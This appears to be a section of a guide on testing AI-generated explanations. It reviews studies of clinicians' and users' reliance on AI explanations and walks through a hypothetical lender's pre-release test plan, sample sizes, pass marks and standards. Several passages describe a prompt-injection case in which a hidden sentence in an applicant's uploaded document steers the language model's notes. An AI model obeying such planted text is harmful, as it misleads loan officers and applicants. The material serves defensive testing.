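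Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that seeing the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised accuracy only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be chance, while confidence rose by 12% and trust by 18%. The 116 clinicians agreed with 63% of the AI's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase wasn't statistically significant either, but plausible effects ranged from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so a serious increase in overreliance remains possible.

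In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant increase. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so on average each diagnosed less than half an image more correctly. The researchers offer several reasons for the better result: the newer AI was more accurate, the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence and trust as they went along, and the system showed only the explanation it was most confident about instead of all of them.

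The two results could reflect the same small benefit of one to three points, or no benefit at all, because the 2025 dermatologists had already seen the same images in the round without explanations. The researchers argue that doctors remember few medical images, but showing half of the participants the explanations first would have been a better safeguard. The 2025 accuracy figures also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it is unclear whether the dermatologists caught more mistakes or just agreed more often with a good system.

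*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and calls the evidence methodologically fragile. It rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the insulin experiment would get the same rating. Feature attributions, including highlighted areas of an image, were more often associated with better opinions of the AI than with better decisions. In several studies, explanations based on similar past cases or familiar medical concepts were associated with improvements in both. A provider of a medical system should therefore not assume that a result for one kind of explanation applies to another.

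### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

An explanation may help people catch a mistake only when it gives them something they can check, which would help explain these results. Fok and Weld argued this in a 2024 paper that Palod and colleagues cite. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, a busy person will either ignore the AI or accept its answer.

Suppose a loan officer handles 40 applications a day, and a full assessment takes 20 minutes. Reassessing every application would take more than 13 hours. An explanation that reads "unstable income" doesn't help, because the officer has to go through the bank statements to find out whether it is true. If it reads "no salary payment in March, April or June (see pages 4, 5 and 7)", the officer can check it in two minutes, which adds up to 80 minutes a day. The officer would then notice if the AI had overlooked a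 salary payment on page 5.

The same check wouldn't reveal that the applicant has a second account, described on page 12, into which an employer paid the missing salary. A short list of references makes it easy to verify what the AI used but doesn't help officers find what it missed. A tester should therefore plant both kinds of error, misread entries and overlooked ones, and report how many of each the officers catch.

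Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could easily check the AI's work because two documents it had relied on were one click away on the same screen. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's degree of certainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. The AI was wrong on half of the eight claims.

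Sixty-four percent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People who saw reasons for the verdict used 39% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 32% for those who saw reasons for the certainty and 36% for those who saw neither.

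Warren and colleagues take this as evidence that people with access to the documents can judge the AI well with any type of explanation. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment couldn't measure their effect. Participants could also choose "do more research", which was easier than declaring the AI wrong and would take time in a real office.

People who were given written reasons were less likely to open all the documents. In the two groups with reasons, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% in the group without them. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the evidence. This saved time and did no detectable harm in a test where the explanations were mostly about the documents on the screen. Providers should still watch for this effect, because if an explanation misdescribed the applicant's file, an officer who hadn't opened the file would miss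 the error.

### Remedies and what they cost

Presenting arguments on both sides is the most promising change to the explanation itself, but its value depends on how often the AI is right. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides accepted 11.1 percentage points fewer wrong answers than people who saw only arguments in favour, and 6.3 points fewer right ones. By the formula for joint accuracy, the change is worthwhile when:

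(1 − p) × 11.1 > p × 6.3

This holds only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, two-sided arguments would lower joint accuracy by about 4.6 points. They could still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a missed melanoma. Compared with showing the answer alone, two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, so they would improve accuracy however often the AI is right. These figures come from small groups, and people would probably accept more answers from a more reliable AI.

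Two-sided arguments may also make people who don't need help less accurate. Among participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem, accuracy was 80% when they saw only the AI's answer and 61.5% when they also saw arguments for and against it. Few participants said this, so the gap may be due to chance, but a lender should check whether experienced loan officers do worse with two-sided explanations than with none.

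The counterarguments need their own test. If a language model can argue equally well against right and wrong recommendations, its arguments will make people more reluctant to accept any recommendation without helping them tell which ones are wrong. A tester can have experts rate the counterarguments without telling them which recommendations are right, and the ratings should be clearly higher when the recommendation is wrong. The radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, so listing alternatives is not a substitute for counterarguments.

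Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's output. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance. It takes more time, because the loan officer has to assess every application in full. It can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed their own ideas, but helped very little afterwards.

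Other ways of slowing people down have a similar problem. In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested several on people who answered logic questions with a language model's help. According to Palod and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. If a provider reports that people accepted fewer wrong outputs, it should also report whether they accepted fewer right ones.

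A display of the AI's certainty takes almost no time to read. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 63% of the AI's verdicts when it was more than 50% certain and 47% when it was less certain. In the 2024 dermatology study, however, clinicians trusted low-certainty diagnoses as much as high-certainty ones, even when the system displayed its certainty. The display is useful only if the AI is wrong more often when it is less certain. A provider can check this using past cases, without recruiting participants.

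A lender could combine these remedies by asking loan officers to decide first only when the AI is uncertain or the score is close to the approval line. If 15% of applications qualify, an officer with 40 applications a day would assess six in full, which would take two hours instead of the 13 needed for all 40. This is worthwhile only if most of the AI's mistakes fall within that 15%. A wrong debt record can lead the AI to refuse an application confidently, with a score far below the line, so before relying on this condition, the lender should count how many known mistakes it would have missed.

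## How is a test before release run, and what counts as a pass?

Suppose the toy lender is about to buy a new system from a provider. It uses the same scoring rule, and a language model turns the points into refusal letters and notes for loan officers. The lender refuses about 20,000 applications a year and wants the explanations tested before it signs the contract. The plan below is an illustration, not taken from any standard, and its pass marks and results are hypothetical.

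### Listing the claims

The testers start by writing down every claim that could turn out to be false. The letter to the applicant who scores 30 contains these:

- The application scored 30, and the lender approves scores of at least 60.
- The lender's records show high debt, no stable income and a long stay at one address.
- The long stay added 10 points.
- A stable income would have raised the score to 60, and low debt alone would have raised it to 50.
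- An employee will review the decision if the applicant asks.

Readers will also assume things the letter doesn't state, such as that postcode played no part or that a steady job will still be enough next year. These assumptions belong on the list because people act on them. The promise of a review doesn't depend on the model, so testers check it by requesting reviews of decisions based on wrong records and seeing whether anyone corrects them.

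The loan officers' notes, the instructions and the sales material need the same testing. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials, so any promises made there are worth testing too.

### Four ways to fail

Each claim can fail because of a careless provider, a dishonest provider, hostile input or a hurried reader:

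| Source of the failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Careless provider | The provider cuts the points for a stable income from 30 to 25 but leaves the old figure in the letter software. The letter gives 60 as the score with a stable income, but the real score would be 55. | Rerun every what-if statement on the version that makes the decisions |
| Dishonest provider | The system refuses real applicants because of their ethnicity but applies a harmless rule to artificial cases. | Compare decisions about real applicants who match in everything else |
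| Hostile input | An applicant uploads a document with a hidden sentence telling the language model to emphasise a "steady career". | Submit each application with no extra sentence, a harmless one and a steering one |
| Hurried reader | An applicant skims the letter, pays off the debt and applies again with a score of 50. | Give readers tasks with right and wrong answers |

The draft European standard requires providers to consider the risk of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes unintentional misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour. That probably covers a hurried loan officer who accepts 40 recommendations a day without opening the files.

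### Who tests, and with what access

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, recommends "effective challenge". This is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get changes made. The guidance says the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk department.

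A provider's own staff can find honest mistakes if their manager isn't also responsible for the launch date. But this doesn't work if the provider is dishonest, because it can choose testers who won't look too closely. The toy lender should therefore pick the testers itself, or at least approve them, and the contract should require that the lender receive the full results, whatever they show.

The testers need to run the version that will go live, with its cut-off, prompts and letter templates. They also need the full log of past decisions to draw their sample from. Before the test starts, the provider commits to a version and its settings. If the provider changes anything during the test, the testers restart the affected parts.

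### Building the cases

The toy lender's rule has only eight possible applicants, so the testers can check every statement about points and scores for all of them. A real model has too many possible applicants to check them all. Even with the toy lender, the wording varies from letter to letter and the records can be wrong, so the testers also need a random sample of real refusals.

Another set of cases comes from testers who try to make the system fail. They might look for applicants with missing payslips, two jobs or a score just below 60. If they try 200 such cases and find 20 misleading letters, the 10% rate can't be applied to all letters, because the testers chose cases where they expected trouble, and a more skilful team might have found 60 in the same system. The 20 letters may also all come from one fault, since the testers probably tried variations on the first failure they found.

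To turn a finding like this into a rate, the testers need to know how many real applicants it affects. If the letters can be misleading when two months of payslips are missing, the testers can search the log for refusals with that gap. Suppose 150 of the last 10,000 refusals have it, and 60 of those produce misleading letters. The fault then affects 0.6% of refusals. A hostile input has no stable rate, because applicants will use a trick more often once it spreads online.

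### Planting faults

If the testers find nothing wrong, the lender needs to know whether they would have noticed a fault. To measure this, someone outside the team writes 60 faulty letters and mixes them with 100 correct ones. The faulty letters include ten of each kind: a wrong record, a reversed effect, a missing main reason, an old cut-off, a false what-if statement, and another applicant's data.

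Suppose the testers catch 54 of the 60 faults, including all 50 of the other five kinds but only four of the ten missing reasons. Their detection rate is 90% overall but 40% for missing reasons, because people notice a false sentence more easily than a missing one. If the testers then found no missing reasons in a random sample large enough to put the rate below 1%, that limit would have to be divided by 0.4 to allow for the ones they overlook, which raises it to 2.5%.

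The testers therefore start writing down the reasons from the points table before they open each letter. In a new batch of 20 letters with missing reasons, they catch 19. The 100 correct letters are used to check for false alarms, since a tester who flagged every letter would catch every fault.

The search for rigging needs a similar check. Someone builds ten copies of the system, five of which discriminate against real applicants but behave well on artificial ones. A team that knows five are rigged has a 1 in 252 chance of identifying all five by guessing.

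### How many letters are enough

If a share *p* of all letters mislead, the chance that *n* random letters contain no misleading ones is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of letters were misleading, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if testers find no misleading letters in 300, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a test finds none, dividing 3 by the number of letters gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

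A random sample of 50 letters is enough to expose a very bad explanation layer. If 7% of letters mislead, the sample will contain no misleading letters only about 3% of the time. But a clean sample can't show that a layer is good, because if 2% of letters misled, the sample would still be clean 36% of the time.

Allowing no failures is hard on good systems. Each plan in this table gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but the smaller ones often reject a layer that misleads only one applicant in 500:

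| Letters checked | Misleading letters allowed | Chance of rejecting a layer with a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 45% |
| 473 | 1 | 24% |
| 628 | 2 | 13% |
| 773 | 3 | 7% |

The provider has to choose a plan before the test. If it can extend the sample from 299 letters to 473 after finding one misleading letter, the probability that a layer with a true rate of 1% misleading letters will pass rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

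The overall rate can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 10% of letters mislead applicants from a group that makes up 5% of refusals, and all other letters are fine. The overall rate is only 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 letters has a 22% chance of containing no misleading ones. That sample would include only about 15 letters to the group. To show that the group's own rate is below 1%, the testers need as many letters from that group as they would need to show the same for the whole population.

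Testing several groups makes it more likely that a good system will fail somewhere. With five groups, 299 letters from each and no failures allowed, a layer with a true failure rate of 0.2% in every group would fail in at least one of them 95% of the time. Checking 773 letters per group and allowing three failures in each reduces this to 31% but requires 3,865 letters in total. Automatic checks can do much of this checking if they also catch the planted faults. If a group has too few past refusals for any of these plans, the testers should check every refusal in that group and report the wider uncertainty.

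### What the standards leave open

No published standard appears to set a pass mark for explanations. The draft on AI risk management comes closest. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows an officially published European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard existed by then, and it covers how providers manage quality in general. CEN-CENELEC released drafts on logging (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and human oversight for public comment during 2026.

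The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published more, but mostly as guidance. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) describes methods and where each applies, and includes a clause on evaluating a system's explanation component. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies general software-testing standards to AI. Part 7 of the same series, which will cover red-teaming methods, is still in development.

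NIST provides definitions and measures. The evaluation chapter by Phillips and colleagues describes many ways to measure accuracy and understanding but sets no minimum score for either. They also summarise principles from the UK's data protection authority and the Alan Turing Institute: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the effects on people. These help a lender decide what to measure, but they don't define an acceptable result.

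The US bank guidance refers to each bank's own performance thresholds. It replaced rules from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models among the documents the regulators withdrew at the same time.

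The new guidance also leaves out generative AI. A bank could therefore follow it for a credit model without applying it to the language model that writes the refusal letters, although the regulators still expect suitable controls for such tools. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones.

### Setting the toy lender's pass marks

Without an official number, the lender has to choose its own and defend it. At 20,000 refusals a year, a 1% limit would allow up to 200 misleading letters. The lender might accept this if most of the errors were minor and applicants could easily get a review, but not if they led people to sell a car to pay off the wrong debt. The provider and lender agree on these marks and give a dated copy to the testers before anyone sees a result:

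| What the testers measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Statements about points and scores for all eight possible applicants | All correct |
| Misleading letters in a random sample | At most 3 in 773, overall and in each group |
| Decisions about real applicants who match on income, debt and residence | The same for every gender and ethnic group |
| Steering sentences | None that repeatedly changes a decision or its main reason |
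| Applicants who find a wrong entry in the letter | At least 80% |
| Wrong recommendations that loan officers accept | Fewer with the notes than without, by more than chance would explain |

The system has to meet every mark, because if the scores were averaged, clear writing could make up for false reasons. The last mark requires an improvement, because a system could meet a mark of "no significant increase" just because the study was small. With only ten loan officers, even a large increase in accepted mistakes might not be statistically significant.

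### Running, repairing and retesting

In the first run, the results for the score statements, the matched applicants and the applicants' reading tasks all meet their pass marks. But nine of the 773 random letters are misleading. Six mention only debt and leave out the lack of a stable income, and three say that a long residence lowered the score. At those rates, about 155 letters a year would have the first fault and about 78 the second. One steering sentence puts "steady career" at the top of the loan officer's notes in 18 of 20 attempts. The officers accept 52% of the wrong recommendations with the notes and 50% without them.

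The testers rank these findings by how much they harm people, then by how many people they affect. The missing income comes first because applicants could spend their savings on a debt and still be refused. The loan officers' results come second because the notes don't help with any of the cases they review. The steering sentence is third; it is rare now, but anyone could copy it. The mistake about residence is the least urgent because it is unlikely to change what an applicant does.

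The provider adds an automatic check that compares each letter with the points table and sends a standard template if they differ. The provider also stops the language model from reading uploaded documents directly, and replaces "unstable income" in the officers' notes with the relevant page numbers and the months that have no salary payment.

The testers rerun the original 773 letters to confirm that the known faults are gone, but those letters can't count towards the pass mark because the provider has seen them and could have fixed only those cases. The testers draw 773 new refusals and find two misleading letters, which is a pass. Different people write new steering sentences. New loan officers accept 41% of wrong recommendations with the notes, compared with 50% without them. The testers also need to repeat the applicants' tasks, because more people will now receive the template.

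Every retest gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. A layer with a true rate of 1% passes the letter test about 5% of the time, so it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The final results should therefore list every attempt, and a provider that fails twice should have to explain what caused the faults before it tries again.

### What to do after a failure

Fixing the text is the right response when the model and its scores are sound and only the wording is wrong, as with the toy lender's letters. But a lender shouldn't reword a letter to hide something it describes accurately. If applicants object to a letter that mentions their postcode, deleting the word doesn't change the decision.

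The lender can also limit which applicants the system is used for. Suppose seven of the nine misleading letters went to self-employed applicants, who made up 155 of the 773. The rate of misleading letters was then 4.5% for self-employed applicants and 0.3% for everyone else. The lender could have loan officers handle self-employed applicants and use the system for the rest. But because it would have chosen whom to exclude after seeing the results, it would need to test a new random sample of the remaining applicants before it could count the narrower use as passing.

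Limiting the system to certain cases works only if it detects the cases it shouldn't handle. Phillips and colleagues call this respecting its "knowledge limits", and wrote in 2021 that there was little work on how to evaluate it. The testers can submit applications from self-employed people with unclear job titles and count how many the system processes when it should set them aside. They should also check that those applicants don't wait much longer than others for a decision.

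If nobody can establish why the model refuses people, the lender can only replace it or not release it. Having loan officers decide instead doesn't guarantee honest reasons either. Phillips and colleagues review experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made. The lender should therefore have loan officers decide and explain some of the same test cases, and hold their explanations to the same pass marks.

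### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that providers should usually choose the replacement, a readable model, from the start. As Phillips and colleagues summarise her position, high-stakes decisions should not rely on an opaque model unless someone can prove that no readable model is equally accurate. A readable model, such as a short decision tree or a table of points, is its own explanation, so there is no separate method that could misdescribe it. A provider can't hide a rule about ethnicity behind a harmless LIME chart if testers can read the rule itself.

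Researchers disagree about the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate. Some of the work that Phillips and colleagues review describes a general trade-off between readability and accuracy, but Rudin denies that there is one. The bail models that Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju trained give her some support, because the logistic regression, whose weights people can read, and the opaque random forest were both highly accurate. But the logistic regression's advice rarely remained valid after the model was retrained, so readable models still need to be tested for this.

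More recent evidence casts doubt on whether seeing a rule is enough. In the FCA's 2025 experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule challenged fewer bad decisions than people who saw only their data. An earlier study that Phillips and colleagues cite found that people predicted the outputs of a less transparent model better than those of a more transparent one, perhaps because the more transparent model overloaded them with information. Some models are also too large for anyone to take in, such as the largest decision tree that Yadav and colleagues audited, which had more than 1,000 nodes.

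A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by training a readable and an opaque model on the same past applications and comparing them on later ones. Suppose the lender has 50,000 applicants a year, and the opaque model judges about 91% of them correctly and the readable one about 90%. The readable model then makes 500 more mistakes a year, which could do more harm than 200 misleading letters. If the gap is 0.1 percentage points, it makes only 50 more, and the lender has little reason to accept a model it can't read.

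For credit files with about ten factors, the provider should start with a readable model and add complexity only if it brings a measured gain. This is less practical for medical scans, where no one could follow a rule about millions of pixels. A provider that chooses a readable model doesn't need to test a post-hoc explanation method, but still needs to test the records, the wording and the readers.

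### What the provider hands over

Once the system passes, the lender has to explain its decisions, but the provider still has most of the evidence. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), describe this as a common problem. Company systems often record what goes into and comes out of an AI service but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. The contract should therefore require the provider to supply:

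- **The limits of the system:** its purpose, the applicants it covers, and the cases that a person must handle.
- **The exact version tested:** the model, cut-off, explanation method, reference applicant, prompts and letter templates.
- **The full results:** the pass marks and when the parties agreed on them, every attempt, the results for each group, and the faults that remain.
- **The means to repeat the test:** the marking instructions, the planted faults and a set of cases, while the testers keep another set secret from the provider.
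- **Records of each decision:** enough detail to recreate any letter later.
- **Notice of changes:** a warning before the provider or one of its suppliers updates anything on this list.

EN ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) provides a standard vocabulary for such disclosures, which can help the two sides write this into a contract. The lender can test the records by asking its own staff to use the log to recreate the letters for 20 past refusals. If they can't recreate one, the lender should find out what information is missing before a refused applicant asks for it.

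Providers may refuse to share their code or data. US bank regulators acknowledge this in their guidance but still expect banks to validate the models they buy, using their own staff or outsiders. If a provider also refuses to let anyone run the system on chosen cases, the lender has no good way to check the reasons it will send out and should buy something else.

### What the deployer tests again

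A pass with one lender's applicants may not carry over to another's. Suppose 0.1% of letters to employees and 2% of letters to self-employed people are misleading. The overall rate would be 0.29% for a lender whose applicants are 10% self-employed, well within a 1% limit, but 1.24% for a lender whose applicants are 60% self-employed. The deployer should therefore repeat the random sample with its own refusals, including any that result from fixed rules or staff overrides that the provider's test left out.

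The lender also needs to test the explanations with its own readers. Loan officers should use the notes at their normal pace and with their usual targets, because with an hour for each file they may catch mistakes they would miss at work. Applicants should receive the final letter in every language the lender uses. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a blog post from a company that sells security testing, describes a similar division of work in the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, under which systems need security tests before release and the organisations that operate them should test again before deployment.

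Later changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model or new cut-off | Score statements, what-if statements, matched applicants and a random sample for each group |
| New language model or prompt | Random sample, planted faults and steering sentences, plus the reading tasks if the style changes |
| New source of data | Checks for wrong records, score statements and a random sample |
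| New layout or translation | Reading tasks |
| New product or type of applicant | The whole exercise |

The US bank guidance similarly recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. Some changes happen without the lender choosing them. A supplier may update a language model it hosts, or the mix of applicants may shift during a recession. If the share of misleading letters rose to 3%, a monthly check of 100 random letters would have a 95% chance of including at least one misleading letter. If the share rose to only 1%, the chance would be 63%, so the lender should also add up the results over several months.
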